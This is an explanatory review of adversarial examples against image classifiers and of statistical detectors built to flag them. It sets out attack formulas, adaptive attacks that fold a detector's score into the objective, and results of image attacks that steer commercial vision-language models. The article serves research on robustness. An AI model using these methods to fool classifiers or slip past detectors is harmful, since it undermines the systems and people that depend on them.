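# Detecting adversarial inputs from the statistics of network layers: the research of 2014 to 2017 and how it fared

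## What is an adversarial example, and how is a detector judged?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, mislabel it. The input is usually an image. An attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and alters its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. An input that nobody has altered to fool the classifier is called a natural input.

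In 2014 and 2015 researchers worked mostly on making adversarial images and on classifying them correctly. In 2016 and 2017 several groups reported that these images leave statistical traces, many of them in the inner layers of the network, and built detectors based on those traces. A detector is a test that flags an input as adversarial so that the system can reject it. The early results looked good, but Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them.

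### From pixels to a label

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The networks in this research turn that list into a label in stages, called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Layer i then computes

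Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ)

where the matrix A and the vector b are parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so as to lower a cost, written J, which is high when the network's output disagrees with the correct labels of the training images. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. Even a small network can output tens of thousands of them for one small colour image, so anyone hunting for statistical traces has plenty of material.

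The last layer outputs one number per class. These numbers are called logits, written Z(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Logits of 5, 2 and 1, for example, become probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network's label is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. Softmax discards some information, because adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two inputs with quite different logits can therefore have the same probabilities.

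Three collections of labelled images recur in the research. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take its images as input at 224 by 224 pixels or a little more.

### Why tiny changes can matter

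*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named adversarial examples. In one demonstration, an imperceptible change to a picture of a vehicle made a network label it an ostrich. Two other findings shaped much of the later research. First, random noise did far less damage than deliberate changes, even when the noise was much larger, so the direction of a change matters more than its size. Second, an image made to fool one network often fooled another with a different architecture or different training data. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker who cannot inspect a network can build a similar one, make images that fool it, and use them against the original.

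The size of the change is called its distortion. Researchers most often measure it by its Euclidean length, or L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L0 distance is the number of pixels changed. No such distance fully captures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), but these distances are easy to compute and widely used. Researchers often write L∞ limits as fractions of 255 because digital images store each value on a scale from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps on that scale.

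A simple calculation makes the noise finding less surprising. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x. An attacker changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative, so every change increases the sum. With n pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, the sum grows by ε·m·n, although no value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and every value changes by 0.01, the sum grows by about 15. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of them cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 0.04.

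Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same thing happens to neural networks because they behave linearly enough, despite their non-linear parts. It is still an open question whether that is the whole explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the origins of adversarial examples mysterious and offer a geometric account. They estimate that, for a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set of images it confidently assigns to a given class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, compared with 10 or 20 for natural images of that class. Such a set passes close to almost any starting image because it extends in nearly every direction.

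### The attacks

A detection rate means little unless the reader knows which attack produced the images, but detector papers name their attacks by abbreviation without explaining them. An attack can be untargeted, aiming for any wrong label, or targeted, aiming for a particular one, which is harder.

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search as an optimisation problem. Their attack minimises a weighted sum of the squared distance from the original image and the network's loss for a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. The attack, called L-BFGS after the numerical optimiser it uses, finds small changes but is slow.

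Goodfellow and colleagues gave up precision for speed. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and the gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss J. The attack moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses. On ImageNet, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that the GoogLeNet network gave to a demonstration image. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

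The basic iterative method, from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats that step with a small step size α:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)))

After each step, the clipping function moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 per step, on a scale of 0 to 255. Because the gradient is recomputed at every step, the changes are finer than those of the fast method, which obscures the picture with noise when ε is large. The researchers also printed altered images and photographed the prints with a phone. The network still misclassified many of the photographed images.

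*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes a saliency-map attack that changes a few pixels heavily. The attack computes how strongly each pixel affects each class score, alters the pixels that most raise the target class's score while lowering the others, and repeats until the label changes or too many pixels have been altered. On MNIST, it reached the chosen wrong class 97% of the time and altered about 4% of the pixels on average. The resulting images look speckled, and their statistics may differ from those of images in which every pixel has changed slightly.

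*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the nearest boundary between two classes. If a two-class classifier were linear, with f(x) = w · x + b and the sign of f as the label, the shortest step to the boundary would be −f(x)·w/‖w‖², along w. Real networks are not linear, so the attack treats the network as linear around the current point, takes the corresponding step, and repeats this until the label changes. It adds a small overshoot (2% in the paper's experiments) to cross the boundary. For GoogLeNet, the average change had a norm 0.19% that of the image. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, roughly 25 times as much.

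The attack that matters most for what follows is Carlini and Wagner's, from 2016. In its L2 form it looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The distance term keeps x′ close to the original x. The term ℓ is computed from the gap between the largest logit of any other class and the logit of the target class t. It is positive while another class has a larger logit than t, and it falls as that gap shrinks. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, x′ stays near x and the label never changes, and if c is too large, the distance term has almost no effect, so the attack finds a good value by bisection.

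The parameter κ sets how confident the attack tries to make the network in the target class. With κ = 0, the attack stops pushing up the target's logit once it matches the highest of the others, so the network only barely classifies the result as the target. With κ = 10, the attack continues until the target's logit leads by 10, which after softmax makes the target about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from one network to another.

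A good part of the attack's strength comes from using logits rather than probabilities. The probability of a wrong class is almost flat near a natural image and changes steeply near the boundary. In their measurements, the gradient of a loss built on probabilities was around 2⁻²⁰ at the start and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both. Logits vary far more evenly. An attacker who knows of a detector can also easily extend the objective by adding the detector's own score to ℓ.

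### From correcting to rejecting

Researchers first tried to build classifiers that label altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data, a method called adversarial training. Their network's error on fast-gradient-sign images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the images it still got wrong was 81.4%. Defensive distillation, proposed later, trained a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack raised it to 100%. In their 2017 survey of detectors, they wrote that no defence had yet managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and that researchers had turned to detection because of this difficulty. Detection seems easier because the system only has to recognise that something is wrong with an image,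 not work out what it really shows. It can then refuse to answer or pass the image to a person.

Nearly a decade later, the problem is only partly solved. The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly both unaltered and under every change within a fixed limit. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still labelled correctly, which can only overstate the true figure. Salvatore and colleagues give the example of a standard CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

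Adversarial training makes networks more robust to attack but less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 adversarially trained models. The 98 CIFAR-10 models tested against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 average 53% accuracy under attack, and the most robust reaches 75%. On ordinary images, they score about eight percentage points below networks of the same or similar architecture trained without it. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four high-performing robust classifiers that get 71 to 80% of natural images right, and 42 to 62% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

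Models that answer questions about images are also vulnerable. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered photographs to make commercial models describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. Out of 100 image pairs, they counted 97 successes against OpenAI's GPT-5, 85 against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70 against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their threshold for success was lenient, a similarity score of 0.3 between two descriptions. When the description must mention or imply all three keywords of the target scene, the figures drop to 22, 17 and 13, still well above what is acceptable for a secure system. Vulnerability also varies a lot between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger distortions, and about 2%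 of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision at every distortion size tried.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is enough to judge a detector on its own. For example, a detector that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%.

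Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve of the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random natural one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUC is convenient but can mislead, because two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. Suppose one made-up detector gives half of all adversarial inputs a higher score than any natural input, and cannot tell the other half from natural inputs. Its AUC is 0.75, and at a false positive rate of 1% it catches just over half of the attacks. A second made-up detector gives natural and adversarial inputs scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres a little less than one standard deviation apart.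 Its AUC is also 0.75, but at a false positive rate of 1% it catches only about 8.5% of the attacks.

That second detector shows what "separable on average" means. If we compared its mean scores on a thousand natural and a thousand adversarial images, the difference would be beyond reasonable doubt, but the score of a single image tells us very little about whether that image is adversarial. Many reported differences between natural and adversarial inputs are differences between groups, which are not enough for a system that must accept or reject images one at a time.

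False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and runs a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 90 of the 100 adversarial inputs. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 natural inputs, or about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for half of the alarms to be correct. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare attacks are.

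The ten missed attacks also matter, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of passing, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one through.

The true positive rate also depends on which images count as adversarial. Kurakin and colleagues, for instance, call every image that their methods produce adversarial, whether or not it fools the network. A true positive rate computed on such a set includes both successful and failed attacks, and the failed ones may be easier or harder to detect.

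### What the attacker knows

These figures depend on who makes the adversarial inputs. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues ranked attackers by their knowledge of the classifier, from someone who has both the network and its training data down to someone who can only collect examples of inputs and outputs. When a detector is added, the attacker's knowledge of the detector matters too. In their 2017 survey, Carlini and Wagner adapted three levels of attacker knowledge from earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues, and these have become the usual terms.

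In a zero-knowledge attack, the attacker targets the classifier and does not know that a detector exists. An adaptive attack aims to fool both the classifier and a known detector, and it is a perfect-knowledge attack when the attacker has all the parameters of both. In a limited-knowledge attack, the attacker knows the detector's type and training method but does not have its parameters or exact training data. The attacker can train a substitute detector on separate data of similar size and quality, create examples that fool the substitute, and rely on them to fool the real detector too.

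It makes sense to test a detector against zero-knowledge attacks first, since a detector that misses them has already failed and knowing more can only help the attacker. Perfect-knowledge attacks come next, because if they fail, limited-knowledge attacks will fail too. Limited-knowledge attacks are therefore worth running only on a detector that stops zero-knowledge attacks but misses perfect-knowledge ones.

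True and false positive rates are enough to judge a detector against a zero-knowledge attack, but judging it against an adaptive attack requires measuring how much distortion the attacker needs. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always replace it with a natural image of another class, which no detector should flag. Carlini and Wagner therefore measure the average L2 distance from the original image to the nearest adversarial example they can find that fools the classifier and evades the detector, and compare it with the distance for the unprotected classifier. A useful detector would increase that distance until the change became visible.

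Carlini and Wagner had already defended the assumption of perfect knowledge for classifiers in their 2016 paper, calling it conservative but realistic. Few companies publish the parameters of their security systems, but an attacker who can only send inputs to a network and read its answers can train a substitute on those answers, attack the substitute with full knowledge, and transfer the result to the original network.

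## Do adversarial inputs come from a different distribution than natural ones?

A statistical detector can work only if adversarial inputs come from a different distribution than natural ones. For images, this means that some arrangements of pixels are more likely in one group than in the other. Researchers expected such a difference before anyone had measured one, because the leading explanations of adversarial examples implied it.

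### Why researchers expected a difference

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" of image space. A test set almost never contains an image from a pocket, but there are so many pockets that every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers (fractions), which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a number picked at random is practically never rational. This idea fits their finding that random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes. Even when noise made MNIST digits hardly readable, 51% of them were still labelled correctly.

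If adversarial inputs sit in such pockets, a good enough estimate of how probable an image is would expose them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that this idea is at least coherent. They described a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It is correct on practically every random number, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to each one. They objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the strong non-linearity of deep networks.

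Another reason to expect a difference is geometric. Random pixel values almost never look like a photograph, so many researchers believe that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with few dimensions inside a space with many, like a sheet of paper in a room. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) built their detectors on the assumption that adversarial inputs lie off this surface. They cited earlier work in which moving an image along the surface changed what it showed. Since an adversarial change doesn't change what the image shows, they reasoned that it must push the image off the surface.

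I's a plausible intuition, but the inference is loose.

Many moves along the surface also leave the content unchanged, since a 7 drawn with a slightly thicker stroke is still a 7. A classifier that mislabels some natural test images also has errors on the surface, and an attacker might reach one of them from a correctly labelled image nearby. Feinman and colleagues presented the idea as an assumption, and they recognised that leaving the surface does not guarantee detection. Measuring distance to the natural images of the new, wrong class detects an altered image that lands far from them, but helps little if the image lands close to them, in a pocket or just across the boundary between the classes.

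Tanay and Griffin offered a more specific geometric account, after first disputing the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues that many tiny changes add up in a weighted sum of pixels. They pointed out that the sum itself also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect of the changes stays the same. To check this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. They also constructed two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples at all. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to use only the right half, so an attacker has to turn black into white, which anybody would notice.

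In their own account, adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes leans too close to the data. Natural images vary a lot in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. Where they hardly vary, the training images do little to fix the angle of the boundary, so it can tilt a long way without costing accuracy. Suppose that the data follow a bell curve in each of two directions, with variance v₁ in a direction that separates the classes and a much smaller variance v₂ in one that does not. Let θ be the angle between the first direction and the perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary tilts from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of inputs that change label is

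(1/π) · [arctan(√(v₂/v₁) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) · tan θ₁)]

With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.000001, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs, which would barely affect measured accuracy. But it reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.99 units to 0.16 for an input one unit from the centre along the first direction.

Nearly all of that short step runs along the second direction, where natural inputs have a standard deviation of 0.001, so the adversarial input ends up about 150 standard deviations from the natural ones. A detector that measured this direction would catch it easily. An attacker who avoided this direction would have to move the full unit, about six times as far.

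How far a boundary tilts depends on the classifier, though. Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers tilted most when training did little to discourage overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019)

 conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, so that the examples which still fool the network stay near the manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* also reports that training against stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to it. If the conjecture is right, lying off the manifold is a feature of how ordinary networks fail, and adversarial inputs need not have it in general.

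### The argument that a difference must exist

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial examples are, by definition, distributed differently from the training data. Each class has a real distribution, and a classifier learns an approximation of it from a limited number of training examples. An adversarial example still belongs to its original class, so it is consistent with the real distribution. But it cannot follow the learned distribution, they argued, because the classifier would then label it correctly. They concluded that a suitable statistical test will detect the difference if it is given enough adversarial examples.

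The conclusion is true, but it gives a detector very little help. The MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner used was 99.4% accurate, so it misclassified 0.6% of natural test images. It misclassified every successful adversarial example, provided that the attack left the correct label unchanged. The probability of misclassification therefore differs by 99.4 percentage points between the two distributions, which makes them almost as different as two distributions can be. But checking whether an image is misclassified requires knowing its correct label, and a system that knew the correct label would not need a detector. The argument does not imply any difference in quantities that a detector can measure without the label, such as pixel statistics or activations.

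The proof also conflates the distribution that the classifier has learned with the distribution that the training images came from. A wrong label shows that the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place, not that the input is unusual among natural images. The network mislabels 0.6% of natural digits, but they are still natural, so a detector would be wrong to flag them as adversarial.

Adversarial examples also have no single distribution. Each attack produces its own, which changes with the attack's settings and the classifier it targets, so a test that separates one kind from natural images may miss another. Grosse and colleagues accepted this limit when they restricted their hypothesis to existing attacks. Detection is harder still when the attacker responds to the detector. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a detector against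 attacks that adapted to it, and noted that the detector then had no fixed data distribution to learn. They considered it an open empirical question whether adversarial inputs were regular enough to detect.

### How to compare two sets of images

Nobody can write down the distribution of natural images, so a test has to work from samples. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Grosse and colleagues used one based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) describes in detail.

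The idea is to look for a function f whose average differs as much as possible between the two distributions, P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = sup ( E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] )

Here X comes from P, Y comes from Q, E means the average, and "sup" means the largest value over all allowed functions. Some restriction on f is essential, because a sufficiently jagged function can separate any two finite sets of different images. The restriction comes from a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two inputs are. Grosse and colleagues chose the Gaussian kernel, whose usual form is

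k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. With a kernel, there is no need to search through functions, because the squared discrepancy reduces to three averages:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[k(X, Y)]

X and X′ are two independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are two from Q. The result is large when inputs resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble inputs from the other one. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. To estimate it from samples x₁…xₙ and y₁…yₘ without bias, one averages over all pairs of different inputs, as in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026):

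1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out pairs with i = j.

The energy distance, which Grosse and colleagues also measured, uses ordinary distances:

D(P, Q) = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Replacing k(x, y) with −‖x − y‖ in the formula for MMD² gives this expression. In *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012) proved more generally that the energy distance equals MMD² for a particular kind of kernel, up to a constant factor.

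Two samples from the same distribution never match perfectly, so the tester must know how large a discrepancy chance alone can produce. A permutation test answers this by shuffling:

1. Compute the discrepancy a between the two samples.
2. Pool all the inputs, deal them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and compute the discrepancy b between those.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which b is at least as large as a.
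4. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05, conclude that the distributions differ.

If both samples come from one distribution, the original split is statistically equivalent to any shuffled one, so the test wrongly reports a difference about 5% of the time. A high p-value is weaker evidence because it can result from identical distributions, samples that are too small, or an unsuitable kernel.

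### What Grosse and colleagues found

Grosse and colleagues applied these measures to the inputs themselves, so their test did not depend on the classifier's inner layers. They used MNIST and two other datasets. DREBIN is a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and MicroRNA is a medical dataset of 3,966 serum samples, 1,280 of them from people with breast cancer. They reduced each app to 955 yes-or-no features and each serum sample to five measurements.

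They attacked neural networks with the fast gradient sign and saliency-map methods. They also attacked simpler classifiers: support vector machines, which here separate classes with a flat boundary, and decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of tests on single features. The attack on a tree finds the nearest endpoint with a different label and changes the feature tested at the fork that leads there.

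As a first check, they measured how far each attack and each of three ordinary image manipulations moved sets of 1,000 MNIST digits from the original data.

| Change to the digits | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 130.85 |
| Decision-tree attack (about 1 pixel) | 0.100 | 130.71 |
| Saliency-map attack (about 20 pixels) | 0.140 | 137.63 |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.90 |
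| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.00 |
| Support-vector-machine attack, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.32 |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 213.97 |
| Gaussian blur (4 pixels) | 1.021 | 128.52 |
| Subsampling (45 pixels) | 2.159 | 102.70 |

Neither column is on the standard scale, so the figures are meaningful only in comparison with the first row. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41), and the energy distance between two sets of natural digits should be close to zero.

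Blur and subsampling raised the MMD more than any attack did, although neither is meant to fool a classifier. Grosse and colleagues wrote that blur significantly raised only the energy distance, but in their own figures the energy distance barely changed and the MMD rose almost tenfold. A large MMD thus shows that a set of images is unusual, but not why. A service that relied on it would react more strongly to blurred images from an unfocused scanner than to adversarial ones.

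They then ran the test itself, with 10,000 rounds of resampling and a threshold of 0.05. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given sample size if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected the idea of a common distribution. These are the smallest sample sizes that met this standard:

| Dataset | Fast gradient sign | Saliency map | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
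| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not run | 50 |

The test usually needed between 10 and 100 inputs to distinguish adversarial data from natural data. On natural data, it found no difference about 95% of the time, as expected with a 5% significance threshold.

Some of these successes are less impressive than they look. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign attack changed pixel values by 0.275, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. On DREBIN, the fast gradient sign and support-vector-machine attacks gave fractional values to features that can only be 0 or 1. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the inputs easy to detect, and a simple check for fractional values would catch each one individually. The failure on MNIST is more informative. The decision-tree attack altered about one pixel per digit,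 enough to change the label, but barely changed either distance measure. The general argument implies that the distributions must differ in this case too, but the test could not detect the difference with 500 examples.

Comparing suspicious inputs with the training data of a single class sometimes reduced the number of inputs needed to detect an attack. For the fast gradient sign attack on DREBIN, the number fell from 50 to 10. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues detected the decision-tree attack with 50 inputs when they used each digit's original class, but failed to detect it with 500 when they used the class the classifier predicted. (These results follow the paper's table; they are reversed in its text.) In practice, a defender has only the predicted class, because knowing the original class would mean already having the correct label.

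The test also became less reliable as the proportion of natural inputs in the batch increased, and it could not identify which inputs were adversarial. To detect individual adversarial inputs, Grosse and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra class for them.

### The choice of kernel

The test later failed against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which raised the question of whether there had been a real difference to find. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that the difference was real and the test had been too weak to detect it. They repeated the Gaussian-kernel test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, and it failed for them too. They partly blamed the kernel's bandwidth, σ, which nobody had tuned. If σ is very small, every pair of different images scores close to 0, and if it is very large, every pair scores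 close to 1, so in both cases the scores barely help to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones. They also blamed comparing raw pixels.

Their own kernel combines the similarity of two images' pixels with the similarity of their activations in a layer near the network's output. They tuned it on 500 natural and 500 suspicious images, then tested it on other images from the same sources. With batches of 500 images and pixel changes of up to 8/255, it had the highest detection rate of the tests they compared for all six attacks. Its false alarm rate on natural images stayed near the intended 5%.

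Gao and colleagues also found a problem with the shuffling. A permutation test assumes that the inputs are independent, but an attacker may make several adversarial images from one original. The resulting dependence can push the false alarm rate above 5%, so they replaced the shuffling with a resampling method that accounts for it.

They also tried to fool the classifier and the test together. Of the images produced this way, 61.34% fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected the images in batches. The attack targeted a version of the kernel with fixed settings, because the full test is retuned for each new source of images. This is good evidence that the attacks tried do shift the distribution, and that the shift is easier to find in a network's activations than in pixels, though finding it still takes a large collection of suspicious images.

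### From a batch to a single input

A small calculation shows why a detector can work on batches but fail on single inputs. Suppose the detector gives each input a score. Scores for natural inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for adversarial inputs follow the same curve shifted to mean 0.5. To keep false alarms at 1% of natural inputs, the detector must flag only scores above 2.33. About 3% of adversarial inputs score that high, so the detector misses the rest.

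Now suppose the detector receives 100 inputs, either all natural or all adversarial, and uses their mean score. Averaging 100 independent scores shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so the threshold for 1% false alarms falls to 0.233. The mean score of an adversarial batch is centred on 0.5, so the detector catches more than 99% of such batches. For a batch of n inputs, the detection rate is Φ(0.5·√n − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

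| Inputs in the batch | Adversarial batches caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

The scores of individual inputs overlap just as much in the last row as in the first. The attacker can also undo most of the gain by mixing adversarial inputs with natural ones. If only 10 of the 100 inputs are adversarial, the expected mean falls to 0.05 and the detection rate drops back to about 3%.

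To catch 99% of single adversarial inputs at the same false alarm rate, the two means would have to be about 4.65 standard deviations apart. A detector could also combine many weaker statistics from one image. If a hundred of them varied independently and each was shifted by half a standard deviation, they would separate single inputs as well as the batch of 100 does. A network's layers produce far more than a hundred numbers for each image, but many of those numbers are correlated, so their count alone does not determine how well they separate adversarial images from natural ones.

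## Which statistics of the layers differ between adversarial and natural images?

Two papers used principal component analysis to look for statistics that would separate adversarial images from natural ones. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) applied it to pixels, and *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) applied it to the inner layers of a network.

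### Principal components

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and many activations in a layer also rise and fall together. Principal component analysis replaces the original axes, one per pixel or activation, with perpendicular directions called principal components. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance.

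To find them, one subtracts the average input m from every input and computes the covariance matrix C, which records how each pair of numbers varies together. This matrix factors as

C = U Λ Uᵀ

The columns of U are the components, and the diagonal entries of Λ, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, are the variances along them. The entries of Uᵀ(x − m) are the coefficients of an input x, which are its positions along the components.

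Suppose an image has only two pixels, which are neighbours. Each pixel's value has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between the two is 0.95. The first principal component is the direction in which both pixels brighten together, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The second is the direction in which one brightens while the other darkens, with a standard deviation of 0.067. Brightening both pixels by 0.05 moves the image 0.17 standard deviations along the first component. Brightening one and darkening the other by 0.05 moves the image the same distance, but this is 1.05 standard deviations along the second component.

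Whitening puts every coefficient on this scale by dividing it by its standard deviation:

Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(x − m)

A whitened coefficient of 3 is three standard deviations from the mean, however much variance its component has. A change too small to notice in the pixels can therefore produce very large coefficients after whitening if it lies along the last components, which have the least variance.

### The last components of the pixels

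Hendrycks and Gimpel whitened each image, kept only the last coefficients and used their variance as the suspicion score. An image scored high if these coefficients were unusually far from zero.

They tested the fast gradient sign method with a step of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and an iterative attack with steps of 1. They kept an altered image only if the classifier gave its randomly chosen target class a probability above 50%. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images.

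| Dataset | Coefficients per image | Coefficients used | AUC, fast gradient sign | AUC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 10,000th to last | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2,500th to last | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| MNIST | 784 | 700th to last | 1.000 | 1.000 |

One number can do so well on single images because it summarises hundreds of measurements. Suppose that the 573 late coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image were independent and followed bell curves. The score of a natural image would then vary around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If an attack added independent noise to every coefficient, with half that coefficient's natural standard deviation, the score would rise to 1.25. This is more than four standard deviations above normal, although hardly any single coefficient would look unusual. Real images are less regular than this. For example, a photograph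 full of fine texture probably has large late coefficients throughout. This irregularity may be why the iterative attack's AUC on photographs is below 1.

The perfect scores deserve less weight because the fast gradient sign method takes one large step, and every image it produced scored more than ten standard deviations above the natural average. On MNIST the gap was more than 10 billion standard deviations, which Carlini and Wagner traced to border pixels that are black in nearly every natural digit.

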